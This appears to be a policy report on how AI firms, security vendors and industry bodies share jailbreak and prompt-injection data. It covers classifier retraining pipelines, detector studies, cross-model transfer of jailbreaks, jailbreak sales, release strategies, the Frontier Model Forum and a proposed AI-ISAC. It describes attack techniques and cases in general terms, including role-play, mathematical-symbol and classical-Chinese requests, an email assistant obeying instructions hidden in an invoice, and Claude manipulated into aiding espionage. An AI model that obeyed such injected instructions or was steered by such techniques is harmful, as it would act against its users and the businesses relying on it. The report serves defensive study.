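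This time harmless users were clearly worse off, because the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless biology would probably reduce that rate.

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, after a report from Amazon described a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says that Anthropic responded with an improved classifier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier blocks the technique but also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the model's return to 1 July.

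The best evidence on the value of a new type of attack comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor updates its guardrail. Staff confirm a new threat, describe it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training items, roughly half of them harmless. The system removes many of the items that the current guardrail already handles well, then retrains the guardrail on the rest and on all the items kept from earlier rounds.

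Sangfor did this for six threats in turn. Three were jailbreak techniques, and three were harmful subjects that the guardrail had not covered. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Threat, in order of training | At the start | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
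| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five rounds of training on other threats raised the score for mathematical symbols by only about 11 points, and one round with examples of that type added another 28. A firm with a very large corpus can therefore still gain a lot from a few dozen examples of a type it lacks. This fits 0DIN's SusFactor experiment, in which removing the feed did the most damage on attack types that the remaining data seemed to cover poorly.

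These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the test items came from the same customers' traffic that revealed the threats. But Ming and colleagues also recreated a published attack for each of the three jailbreak techniques. The guardrail's scores on these rose from 71–82 to 92–97, so its improvement extended beyond attacks found in Sangfor's customer traffic.

For role-play, the gain came almost entirely from fewer false positives. The original guardrail caught 97.4% of attacks but blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play. After training, it caught 97.7% of attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless role-play. A feed that contained only attacks could not have produced this improvement, so a useful shared corpus also needs harmless messages that look like attacks.

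### Old attacks and new types

Defenders can keep up with slow changes in attacks without anyone else's data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data from 2023 and tested it on the rest of a ten-month period. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed about 4% of jailbreaks. When they retrained it every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3%. Retraining it on human labels for every message gave the same result.

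However, the detector needed enough labelled data to start with. With only one week of it, the self-trained version missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, while a version with human labels throughout missed 0.2%. Shared labelled data may therefore be worth more to a new vendor than to one that already has a working detector.

The experiment also made old attacks easier to recognise than they might be in practice. Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks by combining only 76 texts with different harmful requests, so the detector saw many of the same texts repeatedly.

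It did badly on attacks from two automated methods that were absent from its training data, catching 14% of the successful GCG attacks and 10% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. A second system, which tested whether a suspicious text could also make a model answer other harmful questions, caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN. Such a system could find new attacks in a firm's own traffic and make the firm less dependent on outside data, but it had more false positives and can only detect jailbreaks after they work.

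*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another system meant to find unfamiliar attacks automatically. The paper reports that existing guardrails stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks they had not been trained on, while AdaptiveGuard stopped all of them after a median of two updates. After adapting, it had an F1 score of 85% on familiar data. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's two kinds of misinformation, it never adapted, because the messages looked like ordinary text. A report from another firm is most useful in cases like this, where the defender's own monitoring doesn't detect a problem.

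### From a report to a working filter at Cisco

A shared attack example protects nobody until a firm has built, tested and released a defence against it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this. Every night, Cisco's system collects new research papers, security blogs, vulnerability reports and material from threat intelligence vendors. The company's own researchers and analysts add more.

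The system then gives each threat a priority score:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

Here *T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* is the priority of the affected models, *S* is the credibility of the source, and *E* is how easy the attack is to use and to defend against. If the technique scores 5 and the affected models and ease each score 4, an attack reported in a preprint with a credibility of 2 has a priority of 3.67. The same attack reported by a source with a credibility of 5 has a priority of 4.67. A sharing body could therefore speed up a defence by checking an attack and vouching for it.

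*E* also depends on whether examples, or code to generate them, are available. If a firm releases only a general description of an attack, another firm may therefore give that attack lower priority.

Threats that score high enough go to a human analyst. A language model drafts a report, and the analyst checks it and decides what to do. If the attack has a recognisable pattern, staff write a signature, which is a rule that blocks text matching the pattern. They test the signature on Cisco's stored prompts to see whether it would block legitimate messages, try it in a staging system, and then release it gradually to customers.

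Meanwhile, the team adds the technique to a program that generates training data for Cisco's classifiers. Releasing an updated classifier takes days to weeks, because retraining can change its decisions on messages unrelated to the new attack. Cisco first runs the new version in shadow mode, where it scores real traffic but blocks nothing.

Swanda and colleagues give no detection rates and do not say how long signatures usually take, so it is hard to judge how well the system works. Peng and colleagues provide the closest evidence on signatures, having also tested automatically written text patterns. These reduced attacks of the same types more than 15-fold after one example, but did much worse than the retrained classifier on altered versions. Signatures are therefore mainly useful for gaining time while a classifier is retrained.

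Most of Cisco's work starts after it has an example of an attack, and much of that work depends on private resources. Cisco needs analysts to read reports and a large store of harmless prompts to check for false positives. A small vendor could receive the same attack at the same time and have neither, so shared attacks would help it more if they came with a tested signature or an updated open classifier.

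Anthropic can build and test a new classifier in about two hours, but deploying it sometimes takes days. Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours to handle a new threat, including about two hours of staff time. Its old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. None of these times include the delay before someone notices the attack, which sharing could shorten most.

For some attacks, a lack of examples is still the main constraint. Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The exception used a language with little training data, and the models meant to write variants wrote poor ones. Real examples from a firm with customers who speak that language might have helped.

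Faster automatic updates also create a new risk, because an attacker who gets false examples into the training data can weaken the defence. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation at the start of each round partly for this reason. A shared corpus would need similar checks, since one poisoned contribution could affect every member.

### When a jailbreak works on another model

Another firm's attack data is less useful if the attacks do not work on one's own model. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when jailbreaks that work on one model also work on another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 tactics applied to 313 harmful requests) on 20 open-weight models and collected ten responses to each prompt. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request.

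They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score, and counted the jailbreak as successful if its best score was at least 0.5. A jailbreak that gets nine refusals and one response that scores 0.8 has a strength of only 0.08 but still counts as a success.

To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the most similar internal activations in each model. Two models counted as more similar the more of these neighbours they had in common.

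A jailbreak that was strong on one model was more likely to succeed on a similar one. Strength on the first model was never a poor predictor of success on the second when the two were very similar, but it was sometimes good and sometimes poor when they were dissimilar. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

These results are AUROCs, so they measure how well a jailbreak's strength predicts whether it transfers, not how many jailbreaks transfer. The AUROC could be 0.9 even if only 1% of the jailbreaks worked on the second model. Angell and colleagues tested the models without guardrails, so an attack that transfers in their experiment might fail against a commercial product.

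The findings suggest that a firm should first warn developers whose models resemble its own, starting with the strongest jailbreaks it has found. Outsiders cannot measure similarity this way for closed models because they cannot see the activations, so somebody has to run the attacks, as Gray Swan did for 13 models.

Publishing an attack is also more dangerous when it transfers between models, but secrecy may offer less protection than it seems to. Angell and colleagues trained some models on other models' answers to harmless questions, which made each pair more similar. Jailbreaks developed on the trained model worked better on the model it had imitated. A capable attacker could therefore develop jailbreaks on an imitation without access to anyone's attack corpus, though less capable attackers would still benefit from a published corpus.

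### Measured and assumed use by attackers

There is some direct evidence that people copy attacks. Players of Tensor Trust reused attacks that others had used on them, though they were playing a game. In WildChat, a set of real chat logs, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts, or about 0.3%. They looked only at prompts that had drawn a harmful response from a test model, so they would have missed most failed attempts. The count also does not separate jailbreaks that users copied from those they wrote themselves.

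Researchers know much more about what people post. JailbreakHub, one of the main public collections, contains prompts collected from Discord, Reddit and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 of its supposed jailbreaks and found that only about 900 were general-purpose, meaning a user could combine them with any harmful request. Many of the others were long role-plays for one purpose. A public collection can therefore be much less useful to an attacker than its size suggests.

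Piet and colleagues also used old copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks in 2023. The votes indicate which jailbreaks people liked and when each became popular. To estimate daily use, they had to assume that half of users chose jailbreaks by total votes and the other half by recent growth in votes, so their data on how attacks changed over time comes partly from a simulation. Votes also don't measure how long a jailbreak kept working after developers changed their models.

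Criminals advertise jailbreaks too. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the threat intelligence company ZeroFox, reports that someone on a criminal forum described cheap jailbreak prompts for sale through the messaging app Telegram. ZeroFox found Telegram offers for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and one seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model. It found no Telegram offers for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but someone on another forum claimed to have got around Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release, and posted the complete jailbreak file.

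ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify its information, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. The posts show that there is interest in jailbreaks and that some people share them for free, but not how many buyers there are, whether the jailbreaks work, or whether sellers took them from researchers' datasets. There is still no good measure of how often criminals use datasets that defenders have published.

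Companies therefore have to make assumptions when they decide what to withhold. A draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic published in 2026, gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is public. A technique that took months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero. This is a reasonable way to judge how easily an attacker could obtain a technique, but it does not measure how many attackers obtain it.

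In 2025, Anthropic assumed that the most likely threat to its protections against chemical and biological weapons was criminals using publicly known jailbreaks, and that these criminals were unlikely to obtain an effective private jailbreak on the black market. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If these assumptions are right, fixing jailbreaks quickly matters a great deal, and publishing one before it is fixed could do real harm.

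### A limit on every corpus

A defence that does well on a fixed set of attacks often fails against attackers who adapt to it, as Anthropic acknowledges in its work on newer classifiers. A corpus of known attacks, whether public or private, can therefore help a firm stop people who reuse or slightly change those attacks, but it cannot guarantee protection from someone who keeps trying until something works.

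This limit remains even if the corpus is kept secret, because attackers can test messages on the product and learn from what it blocks. The HarmBench experiment does not contradict this limit, because it used no new jailbreak methods. Stopping reused attacks is still worthwhile if most attackers have neither the time nor the skill to develop their own.

### Comparing open, delayed and closed release

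None of these experiments compares different ways of releasing the same attacks. An example with invented numbers shows what such a comparison would need to measure. Ten products have the same weakness, and attackers who find it independently succeed once a day against each unprotected product. Four firms belong to a closed group and can repair their products in two days. The other six need ten days to repair theirs after learning of the attack, and would take 180 days to discover it and make the repair on their own. Publication multiplies the number of successful attacks on unprotected products by *m*.

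| Release | Successful attacks in total | If *m* is 5 | If *m* is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open immediately | 68*m* | 340 | 1,360 |
| Closed group only | 1,088 | 1,088 | 1,088 |
| Closed group, then public after 30 days | 188 + 60*m* | 488 | 1,388 |
| All ten firms privately, then public after 30 days | 68 | 68 | 68 |

Open release is better than a closed group if *m* is below 16. With these numbers, a delay can be the best choice only if the six outside firms hear about the attack before the public does. Otherwise, it just postpones the dangerous period between publication and repair. The last row is so much better because every firm finishes its repair before attackers can read about the weakness, but that might not be possible for a flaw in a model.

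An experiment to estimate *m* would have to compare attackers who have the published examples with similarly skilled attackers who have only what was already public. It would also have to let both groups adapt to the updated defences. Otherwise, it would measure only how well a classifier recognises old attacks.

For defenders, the researchers would need to record how long each firm takes to deploy a working fix, including firms without a threat intelligence team. They should compare attack success at the same false positive rate and count the harmless messages that each update blocks. They would also need to know how often attackers and defenders find the same attack independently, and whether people submit fewer attacks when the holder plans to give them away.

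Anyone can copy a public release, so researchers would find it difficult to show one to only some attackers. They could instead randomly assign whole types of attack to open, delayed or closed release, as long as the types are different enough that learning one does not help much with another. 0DIN would be well placed to try this with its hidden low-severity reports. It could publish them on randomly chosen dates and ask several guardrail vendors to count matching attacks in their traffic before and after each release.

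## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing among the largest laboratories

The largest American laboratories already have a closed group much like the one in the last example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page.

### The agreement of March 2025

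In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, other adversarial inputs and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from)
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, with details of who is behind them and how they work
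- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, and only members receive what the others share. The agreement's purpose is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety. A universal jailbreak that gets answers about nerve agents clearly qualifies. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak one company's files is a less clear case, because it fits the definition of a vulnerability but not the agreement's purpose. Most of the product flaws in section 5 were of this kind.

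The Forum had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other firms. Anthropic's confidential briefing on many-shot jailbreaking may have been one of these cases.

The Forum has published descriptions of the agreement but not its text. The fullest description, the issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), lists nine permitted uses of shared information. A member may use another's jailbreak to test its own models, improve its safeguards or generate synthetic training data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use the jailbreak for anything outside the list, which presumably rules out telling customers that a rival's model is easy to break.

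### One jailbreak, from discovery to use

Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds a jailbreak that gets ChatGPT to help with a biological weapon, and the same jailbreak works on Google's Gemini. The table shows how information about the jailbreak would get from OpenAI to Google.

| Step | Documented | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the jailbreak | The agreement covers jailbreaks | Whether there is a minimum severity |
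| OpenAI decides whether to share it | Sharing is voluntary | How often members decide against it |
| OpenAI prepares a report | Members can share the attack itself as well as a description | Who has to approve the report, and how long that takes |
| Google receives the report | The exchange is confidential and open only to members | Whether all members get it at once, and whether the Forum keeps a copy |
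| Google tests Gemini | The permitted uses include this | Which staff may see the text |
| Google updates its safeguards | The permitted uses include this too | Whether it does so, and how soon |
| Google replies to OpenAI | Nothing | Whether a recipient has to report that an attack worked |

The time OpenAI takes to approve the report could matter more than anything Google does afterwards. Anthropic can retrain a classifier within hours. If a laboratory that fast has to wait three weeks for a rival's lawyers to approve a report, nearly all of the delay comes before its engineers start work.

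The table also starts with a discovery inside a member firm. An outside researcher cannot submit a jailbreak to the Forum under this agreement and has to find a member that will accept it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. They also tried the feedback buttons in Google's product, which gave them no way to describe an attack method and did not confirm that anyone had received their report. Google cannot pass a jailbreak on to the other five members if it never receives the report.

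### What the members have shared

Eleven months after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories". They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

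A repository is presumably a collection, so at least one member seems to have shared more than single reports. The term applies to both the public JailbreakDB and a laboratory's private record of every attack that beat its safeguards. The private record would be worth far more to a competitor, and the update does not specify which kind the members exchanged.

In the May brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it names none of these improvements. It also promised updates in the coming months, but by September its list of publications had no newer report on the subject.

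The Forum has not disclosed how many jailbreaks members have shared, how many members contributed, how long reports took to arrive, how often a member refused, or whether sharing lowered any attack success rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Yearly totals would not help attackers or reveal what each firm contributed. Measuring the effect on attack success would take more work, but a member could run an ablation like 0DIN's on the shared attacks and publish only the result.

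A common severity scale would make such statistics more meaningful, since a hundred trivial jailbreaks may matter less than a single universal one. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Forum proposed one in November. The scale grades a jailbreak on the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, much as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates software flaws.

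FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave runs, has provided some outside evidence on how well members' defences work. It tested four models under identical conditions to find out how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from the non-member SpaceXAI, could each be jailbroken for under $300.

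Sixteen months of sharing had therefore not brought the members' defences to the same level. Gemini might have been even easier to break without the sharing, so this does not show that the sharing failed. It is more likely that Google lacked something other than attack data. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, and a firm that has not deployed those defences will gain little from receiving more jailbreaks.

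Standards might do more about that than sharing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a new standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

### Fear of regulators, courts and antitrust law

The May brief warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if firms fear it will lead to regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It advises governments not to let participation in a sharing group trigger a duty to report incidents. In slides with the same title for a NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum said it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

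The advice to keep sharing separate from regulatory reporting is sound but incomplete. If telling five competitors about a jailbreak obliged OpenAI to report it to a regulator, its lawyers might well recommend telling nobody. But the separation also means that six companies could know about a dangerous jailbreak while the government does not. A duty to report the most severe jailbreaks, whether or not a firm had shared them, would avoid both problems.

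Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, raised related points before a committee of the US Congress in June. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked the government to clarify what security information firms can exchange under antitrust and export control law, and when it might have to make public what firms tell it voluntarily. Meserole also recommended strengthening existing channels over creating new institutions. The Forum runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in that recommendation.

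Antitrust law does not forbid competitors from exchanging jailbreaks, but US agencies pursue competitors for exchanging commercially sensitive information. A jailbreak report need not contain prices or launch dates, but it could still reveal what an unreleased model can do. If members also agreed on which requests all their models should refuse, they would be deciding together what to sell.

Firms have had little official guidance on what antitrust law lets them share. CEI, a think tank that favours less regulation, complains that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Justice Department acknowledges that the withdrawal left industry without guidance. On 23 February 2026, the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights*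 (2026) notes that they also signalled continued enforcement against the sharing of sensitive information. In response, CEI asked for safe harbours for AI safety and security, meaning types of cooperation that the agencies would promise not to challenge.

A firm can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security points out that this often takes months. By then, a jailbreak may no longer work.

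These worries are probably sincere but also convenient for a firm that would rather not help its rivals. The Forum reports that its members exchanged jailbreak repositories while complying with antitrust law. Legal uncertainty may explain why lawyers are slow to approve a new kind of exchange or a new member, but it poorly explains why an existing member would have shared no jailbreaks at all.

### Sharing evidence of model copying

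Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. This means training a model on the outputs of another against the wishes of the other model's owner, in this case by breaking the owner's terms of service.

The companies have a safety argument for cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that a copy can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Meserole told Congress that if the copier then releases the model openly, criminals can use it without any safeguards, so they don't need a jailbreak.

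They also have a commercial reason to share, which is much stronger here than for jailbreaks. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI which accounts a copier has been using. If OpenAI blocks them, the copier gets a worse model and takes fewer customers from Anthropic. Anthropic therefore gains even if OpenAI never shares anything in return.

If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, OpenAI's product gets safer but Anthropic's does not. Anthropic benefits only if OpenAI shares jailbreaks in return, or if a disaster involving ChatGPT would have damaged the whole industry. Sharing may even hurt Anthropic, because a rival's weak safeguards can send customers to Anthropic. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, customers who wanted a comparable model had to look elsewhere.

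Members had still shared jailbreaks before Bloomberg's report, so the weaker incentive did not stop them altogether, but it may have affected how much they shared and how quickly. The Forum could check this by comparing reports about copying with reports about jailbreaks, both in number and in usual delay.

Cooperation against copying seems limited, even with money at stake. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Bloomberg, writes that the companies were still unsure what they could lawfully share. Just Security uses the lack of a coordinated response to copying as its example of how antitrust fears deter useful cooperation. The legal risk is arguably higher than with jailbreaks, because cooperation against copying involves several competitors acting together against others.

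### Inside and outside the club

The Forum's narrow membership has advantages. Six recipients are less likely to leak a biological jailbreak than sixty. Their models include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a repair at each member protects a very large number of users and the businesses that build products on those models. The Forum also argues that a narrow scope brings together teams who work on the same problems and spares them reports they cannot use. Its *Progress Update* adds that some of the tools it is developing are too sensitive to release publicly.

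Closed membership stops outsiders from free riding, but not necessarily members. The club in section 1 admitted only vendors that contributed, whereas the Forum's agreement is voluntary. Unless the Forum has an unpublished rule about contributions, a member can read what the others share without contributing anything. In a group of six, the others would probably notice, but they may have no way to respond except by sharing less themselves.

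The Forum leaves out SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, along with the academics who develop many of the published defences. Just Security notes that it also leaves out all startups and smaller companies. How much harm this does depends on the type of attack. Someone who wants help with a weapon can switch models, as Pliny pointed out, so repairing six developers' models achieves much less if someone can still break Grok for under $300.

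For prompt injection, businesses that deploy AI lose the most. A bank that builds an agent on Claude benefits when Anthropic makes Claude more resistant to it, but the bank also decides which files the agent can open and which actions need a person's approval. To make those decisions well, it needs to know what attackers are trying. A description of the attacks would often be enough, and the Forum could publish one without the attack text.

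Like Longpre and colleagues, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to pass each jailbreak to every affected laboratory. Their clearinghouse would take reports from any vetted researcher, grade them on a common scale and notify the relevant government bodies. It would also host shared datasets for training classifiers, and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them. Researchers could publish their findings after a limited embargo. The participating laboratories would fund the bounties, which could make the clearinghouse reluctant to criticise them. Its collection of every laboratory's worst jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for theft.

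Those risks are manageable, and the proposal would fix two weaknesses of the Forum. Outside researchers would have somewhere to send a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and no developer could keep a report from the others. The clearinghouse could still withhold the jailbreak's text from the public for as long as the attack worked, so it would preserve most of what the Forum's confidentiality protects.

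The Forum's plans for expansion are more modest. In February, it announced that it would pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on the pilot. Transfer tests like Gray Swan's could help it choose the first participants by showing which developers' models are vulnerable to members' worst jailbreaks.

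## ISACs and the proposed American AI-ISAC

A bank that builds an agent on Claude cannot join the Frontier Model Forum, but it may well belong to an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes ISACs as central hubs where owners and operators of key infrastructure, such as water systems, banks and hospitals, share data on threats. In July 2025, the White House proposed an ISAC for AI.

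### How an ISAC works

An ISAC's members tell its staff about attacks, and the staff check the reports, combine them and warn the other members.

Suppose an AI-ISAC existed and a bank's email assistant obeyed instructions hidden in an invoice. The bank would send the ISAC the invoice text, the model version and a record of what the assistant did. The ISAC's staff would remove the bank's name and its customers' details, and perhaps try the text on other models. They would then warn members who run similar assistants.

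Removing a bank's name from an attack report protects the bank well, because hundreds of companies may use the same model. It protects the model's developer much less, because a report that an attack works on Claude is about Anthropic, whoever sent it, and leaving out the model's name would make the warning far less useful. An ISAC for AI could therefore offer anonymity to companies that deploy models, but little to the laboratories that develop them.

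Many ISACs label their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets out how far a recipient may pass information on.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
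| Clear | Anyone |

A working jailbreak might be red or amber, and a general description of it green. The labels depend on trust, since nothing stops a dishonest recipient from copying the text. They also restrict who may see the information, but not how a recipient may use it. If a vendor trained a classifier on amber attacks and sold it to the public, the buyers would never see the attacks, but both they and the vendor would benefit, and the member that supplied the attacks might object. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses addresses this problem better than colour labels do.

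A closed group can also fail to warn people outside it. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how an information-sharing body for financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU virus in May 2000, hours before the US government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. An earlier warning might not have stopped it, but would have given the agencies several more hours.

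### Security vendors that have to contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer precedent for companies such as Lakera and 0DIN, because its members are competing security vendors. Like the club in section 1, it makes contribution a condition of membership, so a vendor cannot read the others' data without sharing its own. Check Point, which now owns Lakera, and Cisco were both founding members when the Alliance became a non-profit in 2017. Both hold AI attack data and already have experience exchanging other threat data with rivals.

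For jailbreaks, a rule of this kind would work better if it counted the attacks that get past at least one other member's guardrail, rather than all the records a member submits. A member could meet any quota of records by using a language model to turn one old attack into a thousand variants. The Alliance's staff could test each attack privately and share it only after accepting it.

A member could still submit only the attacks it valued least, but others might find those useful, as Sangfor's experience with unfamiliar types of attack suggests.

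### From the AI Action Plan to December 2026

President Trump's AI Action Plan made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for creating an AI-ISAC, working with the Commerce Department's CAISI and the White House's cyber director. Its purpose, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is to promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

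On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, said that government and industry were still discussing the AI-ISAC. Nextgov reports that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, and that Andersen knew of no timeline. Ten months later, there is no sign of a launch.

The White House has meanwhile set up other bodies. In July, it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA had no visible role in it. A month later, CISA still had none, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work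 with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

The task force is taking on some of the same work as the proposed AI-ISAC without the agency that was discussing the ISAC in February, which is a bad sign for the ISAC. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that the task force has subcommittees for coordination with infrastructure operators and for incident reporting. On 12 November, its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They do not appear to have adopted anything.

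A private organisation was already using the name AI-ISAC in 2024, when its executive director, Sidney Pearl, discussed it on the Redefining CyberSecurity Podcast. It is separate from the government's proposed AI-ISAC, and its existence is not evidence that the government's version has started work.

### A new body or the existing ones

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, opposes creating a separate one for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Existing ISACs know their sectors and can tailor warnings to them, exchange information through a national council, and already have trusted channels for receiving sensitive intelligence. IT-ISAC adds that the government can already share any information it has about AI threats.

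IT-ISAC has an interest in this question, because a new body might compete with it for members and attention, but it is right about attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A bank needs to recognise a phishing email whether a person or a language model wrote it, and the bank's existing ISAC can help with that.

The argument for sector-based ISACs is weaker for attacks on AI systems. An ISAC for hospitals is unlikely to have staff who can test a jailbreak and retrain a classifier. The flaw may also be in a model that hospitals, banks and water companies all use, so it makes little sense for each sector's ISAC to investigate it separately.

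Part of Andersen's case for the AI-ISAC was that, if the government designed it well, the industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But the largest laboratories had already signed their own sharing agreement four months before the AI Action Plan came out. Andersen also wanted to avoid duplicating private companies' work, which will be difficult unless the AI-ISAC concentrates on companies outside the Forum.

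A small specialist team inside an existing ISAC might be enough. It could test attacks on the most widely used models, send the full text to the developers, and give the other ISACs descriptions and filters for their members. The team would cost less than a new organisation and would not have to wait for the White House to approve a memo.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urges the government to give AI the same status as sectors such as energy, with CISA as the lead agency. The AI-ISAC could then serve AI companies as other ISACs serve their sectors. But banks and hospitals that deploy AI would remain in their own sectors, so they would still need a way to exchange attack data with AI companies.

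### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI and flaws found by AI

Officials often use "AI threats" for three different problems: attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injections; attacks carried out with AI, such as phishing campaigns written by a chatbot; and ordinary software flaws that AI can find, such as those in a web browser's code. Each calls for different data. Someone defending a chatbot needs attack prompts and responses, while a browser's maker needs a description of the faulty code.

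Members of an AI-ISAC may need different information about the same incident. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude into carrying out 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. Other AI developers would want to know how the group manipulated Claude, while the companies it spied on would care more about how it entered their networks. An AI-ISAC that sent the same report to the developers and the targeted companies would give each of them a lot of information they could not use.

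Cybersecurity Dive expected the AI-ISAC to help the government warn companies about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Only the last is clearly about attacks on AI. The AI-ISAC could therefore meet its goals while exchanging few jailbreaks.

| Body | Main subject | Connection to jailbreak or injection data |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Attacks on AI, copying and dangerous capabilities | Members report sharing jailbreak repositories |
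| CISA's 2025 playbook | Attacks on AI | Asks for the attack prompt and the response |
| MITRE's incident-sharing scheme | Attacks on AI | Collects reports of incidents |
| Proposed AI-ISAC | Attacks on AI and attacks with AI | Not launched |
| IT-ISAC | Attacks of all kinds, including those with AI | Has forums for AI-related threats |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found by AI | Handles reports of vulnerabilities |

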